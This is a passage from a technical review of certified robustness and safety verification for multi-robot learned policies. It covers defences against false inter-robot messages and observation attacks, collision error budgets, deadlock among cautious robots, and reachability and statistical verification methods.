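Robots that share their positions or plans by radio have another source of error. A hacked robot can report any position at all, so a small ball around each message doesn't contain the possible errors. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, instead limit how many messages are false. In a team of N, a robot receives N − 1 messages at each step, and the attacker may replace any C of them, provided that

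C < (N − 1)/2.

The ablated message ensemble defence trains a policy that receives only k randomly chosen messages. In use, the robot runs this policy on every possible set of k messages, then takes the most common action if the actions come from a fixed list, or the median if they are continuous.

In a team of ten robots, each robot receives nine messages, which form 36 pairs when k = 2. If two of the messages are false, 21 pairs are clean and 15 contain a false message. For continuous actions, the guarantee requires more than half of the pairs to be clean, so it holds in this case. With three false messages, only 15 pairs are clean and the guarantee fails.

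| Messages per set (k) | Number of sets | False messages tolerated, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 |

The policy can tolerate just under half of its messages being false only if it looks at one message at a time. Looking at more messages at a time gives it more information but lowers this limit.

For a fixed list of actions, the winner must have more votes than the number of sets that could contain a false message. In the example, up to 15 pairs could contain one, so the winner needs at least 16 votes. The robot can check this at every step. If the condition holds, at least one clean pair supports the winning action, though most clean pairs may support other actions. For example, if the clean pairs split into ten for "left", ten for "straight" and one for "right", the attacker can add 15 votes to "right", which then wins with 16.

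If the condition holds at every step, the robot's total reward is at least the lowest that the policy could earn with randomly chosen clean messages. This guarantee doesn't rule out a collision if the policy sometimes crashes when it sees only two messages. The proof also assumes that the other agents' policies are fixed.

For continuous actions, the guarantee keeps each component of the action within the range suggested by clean sets. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving speed, where 45 miles per hour should be safe if clean messages suggest 40 or 50. This reasoning can fail when a robot steers round an obstacle. Suppose ten clean pairs suggest 20 degrees left, 11 suggest 20 degrees right, and the attacker makes the other 15 suggest straight ahead. The median is then straight ahead, which is within the guaranteed range but leads into the obstacle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge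 that the range can contain unsafe actions in extreme cases, but collision avoidance routinely involves a choice between left and right.

In tests with nine agents searching for food and ten managing stock, using k = 2, the defence kept the victim's reward close to its level without an attack when one or two messages were false. With three false messages, the reward was still higher than without the defence. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages.

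These tasks suit the method because the messages overlap. Several agents may report the same food or similar demand, so the robot can do without any one report. A robot's message about its own position has no such substitute. Suppose a robot can't see a neighbour coming round a corner and depends on the neighbour's radio message. Only eight of the 36 pairs include that message, so the other 28 would probably vote to drive on, even with no attacker present. The LEARN drones, which receive messages from just two neighbours, couldn't tolerate a single false message.

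Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, create the missing overlap by having robots relay each other's messages. An attacker may alter up to F transmissions per step. If F = 1 and the network is suitable, a robot can accept a message once it has two identical copies, because the attacker can forge only one. In a suitable network, a chain of robots connects any two robots, and each consecutive pair in the chain shares at least r neighbours, where r is more than 2F and a direct link counts as one shared neighbour. Any pair that shares fewer than r neighbours may share at most r − 2F − 1. Lee and Panagou prove that on such a network, if the robots' value estimates are linear in fixed features, the robots learn exactly what they would have learned without an attack.

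That proof covers training and assumes that the robots themselves are honest. Relaying could also protect messages during deployment, but it only confirms what a robot sent. A robot with a faulty position estimate would send the same wrong position to everyone, and relaying would not detect the error.

*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) considers the opposite case, in which every message may be slightly wrong. Its method, CroMAC, merges the messages into one internal description of the situation. Interval bounds then give a lower limit on each action's Q-value, and the agent picks the action with the highest limit, much as CARRL does. During training, the bounds apply to a description computed from the true state, and the description built from messages is only trained to resemble it. The certificate therefore depends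 on how well the two match, which training encourages but doesn't guarantee.

A team may face both kinds of error, since ordinary position noise affects every message and a hacked robot can send arbitrary ones. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction*, argue that existing defences are tied to the threat assumed in training. Their module, Herald, predicts each teammate's state and rejects messages that don't fit the prediction. In a StarCraft benchmark, it kept 92.1% of the normal win rate when 90% of messages were lost. Herald can be added to an existing team without retraining its policies, but it gives no certificate.

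### An error budget for the whole team

Unlike these methods, policy smoothing can bound the probability of a collision if we treat the whole team as a single agent. The calculation below uses Kumar and colleagues' formula but is not a published result; they mention multi-agent settings only as future work.

Stack all the robots' observations into one long observation, and add independent noise with σ = 0.2 metres to every position in it. Count an episode as a success if no two robots collide. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works inside, so it applies to the team as it would to one robot. Suppose that 99% of noisy episodes without an attack are free of collisions, and that we are willing to let the guarantee fall to 90%. The budget B for the combined size of all errors then satisfies

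Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.99) − B/0.2 ) = 0.90,

so B = 0.2 × (2.326 − 1.282), or about 0.21 metres. If each of N robots has an error of length d at each of T steps, the errors use d√(NT) of the budget, so

d = B/√(NT).

| Robots with errors | Error per robot and step, 100 steps | Error per robot and step, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 4 | 1.0 cm | 0.52 cm |
| 10 | 0.66 cm | 0.33 cm |
| 50 | 0.30 cm | 0.15 cm |

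The error d covers everything a robot observes at one step. If each of ten robots observes the other nine, it measures 18 coordinates, and an error of 0.66 cm allows only about 1.6 mm in each.

If each of the ten robots had the 4 cm error from the corridor example at each of 100 steps, the team would use 1.26 metres of budget, and the guaranteed probability of a collision-free episode would be practically zero. The team might still do well in practice, because the formula does not account for how little robots at opposite ends of a warehouse affect each other.

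Team size matters less if only one robot's sensor is faulty. That robot can use the whole budget, so its sensor can be off by up to 2.1 cm per step regardless of team size. But the starting 99% is harder to reach with a large team. If each of ten robots avoided collisions in 99% of episodes, independently of the others, the whole team would avoid them in only 90%, and the same budget would lower the guarantee to about 60%. Proving the 99% also takes many simulations. At 95% confidence, no more than about 83 of 10,000 noisy episodes may contain a collision.

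Certifying each short encounter separately allows larger errors. If two robots meet for 30 steps, the same budget permits an error of 2.7 cm per step. But each encounter then has its own failure probability of up to 10%, and a robot may have hundreds of encounters in a shift.

### When every robot is cautious

A larger error limit makes a robot keep farther from others, and when all the robots do this, they may get in each other's way. Two robots with a radius of 0.3 metres need 1.2 metres to pass each other. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, that leaves a gap of at most 0.3 metres between them. If each robot's policy allows for an error of 0.28 metres in each coordinate of the other's position, the other robot could be about 0.4 metres from where it appears. Both robots then require a gap of about 0.4 metres between them, which would take a corridor about 1.6 metres wide. Although there is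 room to pass, they will not do so.

In the CARRL tests, the obstacle ignored the robot and drove on to its own goal, so the path would normally clear if the robot kept out of the way. Two cautious robots can't rely on each other to drive on. If their networks learned from neighbours that usually move on, each will overestimate the value of waiting or turning away, and both may wait indefinitely.

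No published experiment appears to have tested this argument with robots that all run a certified policy. The argument also depends on how much space the robots have. On an open warehouse floor, two robots that each keep an extra 0.4 metres away would take slightly longer routes, and the extra distance could make collisions rarer.

There is direct evidence that other safety rules can bring robots to a standstill. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, studied a rule that limits how fast each robot may approach another:

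speed towards the other robot ≤ c (g² − D²) / (4g),

where g is the distance between the robots' centres, D is the smallest distance allowed and c is a constant. Each robot takes the permitted velocity closest to the one it would choose if it were alone. With D = 1 metre and c = 1 per second, the limit is 0.38 metres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart, 0.05 at 1.1 metres, and zero at 1 metre.

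Grover and colleagues proved that two robots always stall if they meet exactly head-on and each has its goal behind the other. Each robot takes the permitted velocity closest to its original one, which in this case is the same direction at a lower speed, so neither turns aside. Making one robot head for its goal more aggressively doesn't help. In an experiment, three real robots following this rule also stalled until someone intervened.

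These robots knew each other's positions exactly and had open floor around them, so neither observation error nor lack of space caused the deadlock. The proof shows that a rule can prevent every collision without getting any robot to its goal. It doesn't show that larger margins make deadlock more common, because two robots in this position stall whatever D is.

Narrow spaces are a known problem for uncertified methods too. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) treats doorways, corridor intersections and hallways as typical causes of deadlock. It describes a controller that detects and prevents deadlock, and includes tests on real robots. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) looks for symmetry between approaching robots and changes speed just enough to break it, so that one arrives first.

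Some methods gain speed by giving up the guarantee. *FASTFUNNELS* (Rajagopal and Chandra, 2026) steers a group of simulated racing cars with a shared elliptical region that changes shape as it moves through gaps. With one to six cars in 14 scenarios, the method completed 89% of runs at an average of 7.73 metres per second, while the other methods that completed any runs averaged at most 1.79. The cars share their planned paths, and the controller can violate the required separation for a penalty, so Rajagopal and Chandra state that the method doesn't guarantee collision avoidance.

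A priority rule could break the deadlock between cautious robots, but it should not depend on uncertain measurements. Suppose the robot nearer to a doorway goes first, and two robots are 1.00 and 1.03 metres from it. If each can mismeasure the other's distance from the doorway by 5 cm, both may calculate that they are nearer and drive in together, or both may wait. A fixed order, such as giving way to the robot with the lower serial number, avoids this as long as each robot can identify the other.

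## What has been measured on robot teams whose observations are attacked?

Several groups have attacked the observations of whole robot teams and measured how many robots still arrived or how close the robots came to each other. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, also computed smoothing certificates for the attacked policies, so we can compare the errors a certificate covers with those in the attack.

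### Four agents on a small grid

Ahmed used POGEMA, a grid simulator in which each agent waits or moves one cell up, down, left or right at every step. Four agents each had to reach their own goal on an 8×8 grid with obstacles in about one cell in ten. Ahmed measured success as the share of agents that reached their goals within 64 steps.

Each agent observes only the 5×5 cells around it, in three layers that mark obstacles, other agents, and a single cell in the direction of the goal. An observation therefore consists of 75 numbers, each 0 or 1. All four agents run the same network, trained with PPO, so they share its weaknesses.

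At every step, the attacker can change each of an agent's 75 inputs by up to ε, as long as the result stays between 0 and 1. Ahmed tested 21 attack settings for 30 episodes each.

| Attack | What it does to the observation | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient attack | Shifts the inputs by ε in the directions that make the agent's usual action less likely | 5 |
| Ten-step gradient attack | Starts from a random error and improves it in ten smaller steps | 5 |
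| Gaussian noise | Adds a random amount to each input | 4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Sets random inputs to 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Channel dropout | Blanks whole layers at random | 3 |

### Training against the attacks

Without an attack, 95.8% of agents running the ordinary policy reached their goals. In the worst of the 21 settings, only 2.5% did (3 of 120 agents).

Ahmed's first defence, Adv-PPO, attacks 30% of the observations during training and adds SA-PPO's penalty on changes in the action, along with a similar penalty for random errors. The attacks target a frozen copy of the ordinary policy. In early trials, the attacks adapted to the policy as it trained, and the policy soon stopped exploring. Ahmed saved the version of the network that did best under attack, because the version with the highest success rate without attacks was usually an earlier, more fragile one.

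The second defence continues from the Adv-PPO network and adds a loss called MACER, which rewards a larger smoothing radius:

max { 0, 0.20 − (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ] }.

Here p_A is the share of noisy copies of the observation for which the network picks its usual action, and p_B is the share for which it picks the runner-up. With σ = 0.10, the loss reaches zero when the network picks the usual action for about 97.7% of the copies and the runner-up for 2.3%. The loss applies only to observations for which the most common action under noise is already the network's usual one. Ahmed gave the loss a small weight because a large weight also stopped the policy from exploring.

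| Training | Success without attack | Average over 21 attacks | Worst attack | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO, then MACER during further training | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| MACER applied afterwards to ordinary PPO | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| MACER applied afterwards to Adv-PPO | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

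The 77.5% is an average over three training runs, which scored 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. All three started from the same Adv-PPO network.

The radius loss may not have caused this improvement, since the certified radius rose only from 0.139 to 0.141, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.016. The further training also attacked 40% of the observations instead of 30% and encouraged more exploration. Ahmed reports no run with these changes but without the radius loss, so we can't tell which change helped. Averaged over all 21 settings, the gain was only 2.4 percentage points.

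In the last two rows, a new network learned from states that an already trained policy had visited. This gave the largest certificates but much lower success, even without an attack. According to Ahmed, success is lower because the new network's actions lead it to states that the original policy never visited, which its training data don't cover. The certificate doesn't reveal this problem because it measures only whether the action is stable.

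### The certificate beside the attack

The certificates apply only to the smoothed policies, so the policy that scored 77.5% has none. Smoothing lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65% in every case. Ahmed therefore recommends using the unsmoothed network and treats the radius as a way to compare training methods.

Even for the smoothed policy, the certificate covers much smaller errors than the attack uses. The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole error. If all 75 inputs change by the same amount, a radius of 0.141 allows each to change by

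0.141 / √75 = 0.016.

An attack with ε = 0.20 can change all 75 inputs by 0.20 each, for a total length of 0.20 × √75 = 1.73, about twelve times the radius. The radius is too small to cover a 0.20 change in just one input. It is also an average over 1,500 observations, so some observations have a smaller radius.

Better training could not have closed this gap. Ahmed certified each observation from 500 noisy samples at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to about 2.2σ, or 0.22, even if every sample gives the same action. Reaching 1.73 with that many samples would require σ of about 0.79. Since the inputs are 0 or 1, noise that strong would move about a quarter of them closer to the wrong value.

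Rounding every input to 0 or 1 would be a much simpler defence and would stop the gradient attacks completely. An input that has moved by 0.20 is still closer to its true value than to the other one, so rounding restores the observation exactly, as it does for any ε below 0.5. Ahmed chose not to add any processing between the sensor and the policy, so the experiments don't include this defence.

Rounding would not help against a phantom obstacle or a missed neighbour, which are more realistic errors for a robot that observes a grid. Each of these errors changes an input by 1, about seven times the certified radius. Salt-and-pepper noise and channel dropout resemble them more closely than the gradient attacks do.

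### How strong were the attacks?

Ahmed attributes the ordinary policy's 2.5% to a single-step attack at ε = 0.20. Under a ten-step attack of the same size, with the lowest result taken from five random starts, the ordinary policy scored 72.5%. More steps should normally find a more harmful error, so the ten-step search clearly missed some of the worst ones. The best defence scored 82.5% under the ten-step attack, only 10 points more than the ordinary policy. At ε = 0.30, the ordinary policy scored 42.5%, Adv-PPO scored 68.3% and the version with the radius loss scored 75.8%.

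The difference may arise because both attacks try to change the next action, which doesn't always keep an agent from its goal. The single-step attack has no randomness, so if it makes an agent push against an obstacle, the agent may observe the same thing at the next step and repeat the move until time runs out. The random starts of the ten-step attack could free the agent. Results from the networks trained afterwards for a larger radius fit this explanation, since on average those networks did slightly better under attack than without one.

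None of the 21 settings used an attacker trained to lower success over a whole episode, so 77.5% may not be the true worst case.

### Arriving without the possibility of a crash

Success in these tests means only that an agent arrived. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule called collision shielding, under which an agent that tries to enter an obstacle stays where it is, as do two agents that try to enter the same cell. The simulator's documentation, *Collision Systems*, gives a different default, in which the agent with the higher number moves and the other stays. A third mode lets agents overlap without penalty.

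Ahmed used the simulator unmodified and does not name the mode. If it was either of the first two modes, no attack could cause a collision, so the 2.5% describes a team that got stuck and the 95% describes a team that arrived with the simulator's help. Two physical robots that chose the same space would need something else to stop them from colliding. The number of moves the simulator blocked would be a better measure of danger, but Ahmed does not report it.

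Another default makes it easier for agents to reach their goals. According to POGEMA's *Environment Modes*, an agent disappears when it reaches its goal, so it can't block the others. In a warehouse, a parked robot is still an obstacle.

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) also warns that mission success alone does not show how much harm an attack does. In its tests, false satellite positioning made obstacles seem farther away than they were. The study therefore compared the drone's perceived clearance with its true clearance, which can reveal a near miss even when the drone reaches its goal.

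### Three cars at a junction

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) studies three cars that meet at a T-junction in the driving simulator CARLA. One goes straight and the other two turn left. The cars can collide, and a collision ends a car's run. All three use the same policy. Each car observes a camera image and five numbers, such as its speed, and also receives information that the other cars' networks extracted from their own observations.

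The attacker changes the camera images over 20 iterations, with ε = 0.1, to make a car accelerate and steer the wrong way. The published formula allows a change of up to 0.1 at every iteration and sets no limit on the total, so the images may have changed by much more than 0.1.

The proposed method, R-CCMARL, trains an extra network to predict collision risk. For two cars whose paths cross, the risk is the time during which both would be in the crossing area, divided by the time during which at least one would be. If one car would be there from second 2 to second 4 and the other from second 3 to second 5, the risk is 1/3. Training also penalises changes in a car's action caused by an attack. The table shows the share of 50 episodes in which each car reached its goal, for R-CCMARL and for MAPPO, the standard multi-agent version of PPO.

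| Cameras attacked | MAPPO: cars 1, 2, 3 | R-CCMARL: cars 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 66%, 78% | 100%, 94%, 100% |
| Car 1 | 80%, 50%, 60% | 98%, 92%, 94% |
| Car 2 | 80%, 0%, 40% | 98%, 82%, 90% |
| Car 3 | 60%, 10%, 10% | 96%, 88%, 88% |
| All | 40%, 0%, 0% | 90%, 78%, 84% |

An attack on one car harmed the others. With MAPPO, attacking only car 3's camera lowered car 2's success rate from 66% to 10%. Car 2 had to deal with a neighbour that drove badly and also sent it false information, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

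A version of R-CCMARL that predicts risk but was not trained against attacks did almost as well as the full method when there were no attacks. With all three cameras attacked, its success rates were 78% for car 1, 8% for car 2 and 70% for car 3, so training against attacks mattered most for car 2.

These figures are success rates for each car. With R-CCMARL and all cameras attacked, the three rates imply that the whole team arrived in 52% to 78% of episodes. Failures include both crashing and leaving the road, which Wang, Wang and Aouf do not count separately. They also trained R-CCMARL on the attack they used in the test, which gives it an advantage over MAPPO.

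At a busier junction with seven other vehicles and all cameras attacked, R-CCMARL's cars succeeded in 56%, 58% and 42% of episodes, compared with 30%, 18% and 24% for ERNIE, another method that trains for robustness. Without an attack, R-CCMARL's cars succeeded in only 76% to 80% of episodes.

### Drones with false positions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures near collisions, in which two simulated delivery drones come within 100 metres of each other. The drones fly along two routes that cross and later merge. Each drone broadcasts its GPS position and chooses once per second whether to speed up, slow down or keep its speed.

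At each step, with probability R, the attacker replaces everything that a drone observes. It can shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, each speed by 2 metres per second and each heading by 5 degrees. Since a drone's own position and a neighbour's can both be wrong, the neighbour can appear up to 170 metres from its true relative position. The false observation is

S − κ · sign(∇V(S)),

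where S is the true state, κ holds the limit for each input, and ∇V(S) shows how the estimated value V changes with each input. This moves every input by its full limit in the direction that lowers the value, and is the exact worst case if V is linear over the perturbation set.

Both the ordinary policy and one trained against this attack had almost no near collisions when observations were accurate. Near collisions became common above R = 0.25 for the ordinary policy and above R = 0.35 for the robust one. At R = 0.95, the ordinary policy averaged about 18 near collisions per episode over 100 episodes, compared with about 5 for the robust one. Zongo and colleagues do not report travel times, so the robust policy may have kept its distance partly by flying more slowly.

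They also prove a limit on the reward lost to false observations:

[ γR/(1 − γ) ] · Q_max · √(2D),

where Q_max is the largest possible absolute Q-value and D measures how much the action probabilities change under attack. With γ = 0.99, R = 0.35 and D = 0.01, the limit is 4.9 times Q_max. Since no loss can exceed twice Q_max, the limit is informative only when D is much smaller.

The attack occurs independently each second, so at R = 0.35 a drone gets an accurate observation every 1.5 seconds on average. Real GPS spoofing can instead move the reported position gradually away from the true one, keeping it plausible throughout. Zongo and colleagues expect their method's advantage to shrink against such attacks.

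Small, persistent errors can also be hard to trace. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) shows that an attacker can falsify one drone's position so that a different drone in the swarm crashes, while the attacked drone avoids its neighbours. Existing defences often ignore position errors of up to 10 metres. These swarms use conventional control rules, so errors can spread between robots even without learned policies.

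Tests on physical robots are rare. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, flew two small drones that had to stay 0.9 metres apart. Each drone estimated its own position by using a neural network to find a ground vehicle in its camera image. The controller was conventional, and the researchers manually created the effects of an attack on one drone.

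In 11 of the 16 flights, the researchers varied how often that drone failed to recognise the vehicle. The error in the drones' relative position was 0.06 metres with no failures and 0.10 metres when 80% of detections failed. At 95%, it reached 0.62 metres in one flight and 0.32 metres in another with a different pattern of failures. The drone coped with most missed detections because a Kalman filter, which combines successive measurements with a model of motion, kept estimating its position from its velocity. That velocity came from an external motion-capture system that the simulated attack did not affect.

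## Can collisions be ruled out by analysing the robots' motion as well as their policies?

Closed-loop verification analyses the robots' policies together with their equations of motion: the policy turns the state into a command, the command changes the state, and the policy then acts on the new state. In the simplest models, motion is linear and time advances in steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t)) + c.

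Here x is the state, π is the policy, and A, B and c describe how the robot moves.

The ACAS Xu aircraft networks show why checking the policy alone is not enough. Most work on them checks single outputs, for example that the network orders a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead traced flights backwards from near collisions, in which two aircraft at the same height come within 500 feet of each other. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, they found flights in which following the networks' advice leads to a near collision.

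### Following the motion forwards

Forward reachability starts from all the states the robots might be in and computes a set that contains every state they could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets includes a collision, no collision can happen within that time. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) applies this to a line of vehicles, each with a neural network that maintains its distance from the vehicle ahead. Because each vehicle responds only to the one in front, the method can compute the sets one vehicle at a time. This took 20.8 seconds for five vehicles, while treating the line as one large system took over 11 hours and gave the same bounds. The largest test covered nine vehicles over half a second of driving, in five steps of 0.1 seconds.

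Unlike vehicles in a line, robots that meet in open space have to choose a side to pass on. Suppose a robot approaches a parked one, starting up to 10 cm to either side of the line through its centre. It passes on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, so a few steps later it could be a metre to either side of the parked robot. These methods usually enclose all possible positions in one convex shape, which has no dents or holes. Any such shape that contains both positions also contains the parked robot between them, so the method cannot rule out a collision even if none is possible. Splitting the starting points into smaller groups helps for most of them, but one group will still contain the border between left and right.

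### Working backwards from a collision

Rober, Everett and How (2022) avoid this problem in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* by starting from the obstacle. Their backreachable set contains every state from which some permitted command would cause a collision at the next step. Their backprojection set contains only the states from which the policy's own command would do so.

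For example, let p be the distance in metres from a moving robot to the centre of a parked robot ahead. The robots collide if p is between −1 and 1. At each step, the moving robot can advance by 0 to 1 metre, and its network sets this distance to 0.5 × ReLU(p − 1), capped at 1 metre.

| Set | Range of p |
|---|---|
| Collision set | −1 to 1 |
| Backreachable set | −1 to 2 |
| Backprojection set, exact | −1 to 1 |
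| Backprojection set, using straight-line bounds on the network | −1 to 1.4 |
| Backprojection set, exact, if the robot can misread p by 0.2 | −1 to 1.2 |

The exact backprojection set is no larger than the collision set, so the only states that lead to a collision are collisions already. A robot that starts outside the collision set is therefore still outside it after one step, and by the same argument after every later step, so it never collides. It also never gets past the parked robot, because it keeps halving the remaining gap.

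The set is hard to compute because a network can't be run in reverse. For example, a ReLU unit that outputs zero could have received any negative input. Rober and colleagues first compute the backreachable set, which depends only on the permitted commands. They then use CROWN's bound propagation to bound the network over that set, and solve linear programs to find the states that could still lead to a collision. In the example, these bounds extend the set to 1.4 metres, so the proof fails even though the policy is safe. Splitting the range at 1 metre makes the bounds exact and completes the proof.

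Sensor error can also invalidate the proof. If the robot can misread the distance by 0.2 metres, it could collide from anywhere up to 1.2 metres away. A network that outputs 0.5 × ReLU(p − 1.2), so that the robot stops 0.2 metres earlier, would be provably safe again.

Rober and colleagues assume linear motion, but a two-wheeled robot's motion is nonlinear because its direction of travel depends on its heading. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes backward sets for nonlinear motion and combines them with forward sets.

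### Two moving robots

Two moving robots can collide anywhere, so tracing every possible collision backwards in floor coordinates would mark the whole floor as dangerous. In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) avoid this with a method called ReBAR (relative backward reachability), which uses the position of one robot relative to the other. All collisions then fall within one small square around zero.

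ReBAR encloses the dangerous relative positions in a polygon, one side at a time. For each side, it picks a direction a and solves this problem:

minimise a · p(t), subject to p(t+1) being in the collision set.

Here p is the relative position, and both robots' networks compute their commands from measurements within ε of the true state. If the minimum is b, every dangerous position satisfies a · p ≥ b, so it lies on one side of a straight line. The lines for several directions a together bound the polygon.

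Each problem is a mixed-integer linear program, in which all formulas are linear but some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables represent whether each undecided ReLU unit is on or off, so the calculation represents the networks exactly. The result is the tightest possible polygon with the chosen directions, although it can include safe positions if the true set has dents.

If the polygon lies inside the collision square, the same step-by-step argument proves that robots starting apart will not collide at any later time step, provided they stay within the range of states analysed. Dong and colleagues obtained this proof for a robot whose network steers it around a parked robot. Forward reachability failed to prove safety in the same test, although the robots never collided in simulation.

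The main test used two moving robots, with networks trained on a million examples to imitate reciprocal velocity obstacles, the geometric rule from the first section. The robots had a radius of 0.5 units in an area of 10 by 10 units, and could move up to 1 unit per step along each axis. Each measured position coordinate could be wrong by 0.5 units. The polygon took 11.2 seconds to compute. It did not fit inside the collision square, so the test did not prove the pair safe everywhere. Simulations confirmed that the robots could collide from some states in which they were still apart. The networks imitated the rule closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001, but the test does not show whether the collisions came from the remaining imitation error, the sensor error or the long time step.

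The polygon is still useful when the proof fails. Before each step, the robots can check whether any relative position consistent with their measurements lies inside it. If none does, they cannot collide at the next step. This check is a small linear program that does not involve the networks, and it took 1.4 milliseconds on average. Dong and colleagues also repeated the backward calculation from each new polygon to find the dangerous positions up to five steps ahead.

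Two of their examples show how knowing the policies improves the check. In the first, robot 2 was at least 1.5 units to the right of robot 1 and no higher, and the check warned of a collision. In the second, robot 2 was at least 1.5 units to the left and no lower, and the check found the next step safe. In both cases the robots were close enough to collide if they drove straight at each other, but their goals led them across each other's path in the first case and apart in the second.

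### From two robots to ten

ReBAR-MA, the extension to larger teams, analyses each pair of robots separately. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and if every pair passes the test, no two robots will collide at any time step. For teams of two to ten, computing the polygon took 201 to 322 seconds per pair, and the online check took 1.3 to 1.6 milliseconds per pair. For ten robots, processing the pairs one after another would take about four hours for the polygons and about 72 milliseconds for the online checks, but both can run in parallel.

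These results show that the calculation is feasible for ten robots, but not that any team of ten is safe. Dong and colleagues had not trained these networks to avoid other robots. Even a team with collision-avoidance policies might be hard to prove safe this way, because each network takes in the state of the whole team. The calculation for one pair therefore has to allow the other eight robots to be anywhere. The proof fails if any arrangement of those eight robots, even a physically impossible one, could make one robot of the pair swerve into the other.

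Several other assumptions separate these tests from a decentralised team:

- The networks received every robot's position and velocity, whereas a decentralised robot has only its own observations.
- Each network in the avoidance pair was trained for one fixed goal. A new goal would need a new network and a new proof.
- The ten-robot networks had only two layers of 20 units, and the method covers only feedforward networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLU.
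- The motion was linear.

The sensor model may also leave out an important case, because the paper's formulas give both networks the same noisy measurement. In the corridor example from the first section, the robots moved to the same side because only one had misread the other's position. If both had used the same wrong position, they would have chosen opposite sides and passed safely. To cover this case, the calculation would have to give each network its own error.

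### Collisions between time steps

ReBAR checks for collisions only at whole time steps. Suppose robot 2 is 1.1 units to the right of robot 1 at one step and 1.1 units above it at the next. The speed limits allow this, and both positions are outside the collision square. But if the robots move in straight lines, halfway through the step their centres are only 0.78 units apart. Their radii add up to 1, so they have collided.

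Bak and Tran, who check for near collisions once a second, mention the standard remedy, which is to enlarge the set from which the analysis starts. In ReBAR's test, the relative position can change by up to 2 units along each axis in one step, or 2.83 units diagonally. If velocities are constant during a step, extending the collision square from 1 to

√( 1² + (2.83/2)² ) = 1.73

units in each direction would cover every collision between steps. With steps a tenth as long, 1.01 units would be enough. Dong and colleagues did not make this correction, so even their successful proof applies only at the time steps.

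### Checking a trained navigation policy

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies a policy that steers one robot by lidar around fixed obstacles. The policy is trained to limit the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, where an episode's cost is the number of steps the robot spends too close to an obstacle. After training, a tool called POLAR encloses the network's outputs between polynomial bounds. For each recorded state, it computes a range guaranteed to contain every speed and turning speed the policy could choose if each input were wrong by up to 0.01.

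The proof covers only these commands. To check for collisions, He and colleagues take nine commands from the range, simulate each for one control step, and count the state as safe if the robot stays more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle. They say that this is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety. The ranges were narrow, about 0.02 metres per second and 0.09 radians per second wide, so commands between the nine are unlikely to move the robot very differently. A more serious limitation is that they simulate only one step ahead, and only from states the robot happened to visit.

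About 99% of states counted as safe both in simulation (99.1%) and on a physical robot (99.2%), but 1.7% of simulated runs and 8% of physical runs ended in a collision. Even in the physical runs that ended in a collision, 91% of states had counted as safe. The error limit of 0.01 came from a noise setting used in training, not from measurements of the sensor.

The network had hidden layers of only 26 units, because POLAR's bounds loosen as networks grow. Each state took 2.5 seconds to check, which is too slow for use while driving. *Case Study* (2024) describes a small wheeled robot that used a related tool, POLAR-Express, for reachability analysis at run time.

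### Statistical verification

If a proof isn't feasible, random simulations can still put an upper bound on the probability of failure. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, simulate the policy for a fixed number of steps from random starting states in a chosen region, with random disturbances. If the policy passes their test, they can state with 99% confidence that at most 1% of such runs would break a safety limit or earn less than a stated return.

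In the simplest version of such a test, 459 runs in a row without a failure are enough, because a policy that fails more than 1% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing (0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0099). When a run fails, Curcio and colleagues add it to the training set, retrain the policy and restart the test. Every retest gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. As with the team certificates, a stricter confidence level for each test would correct this. With 20 tests, each would need about 757 runs instead of 459.

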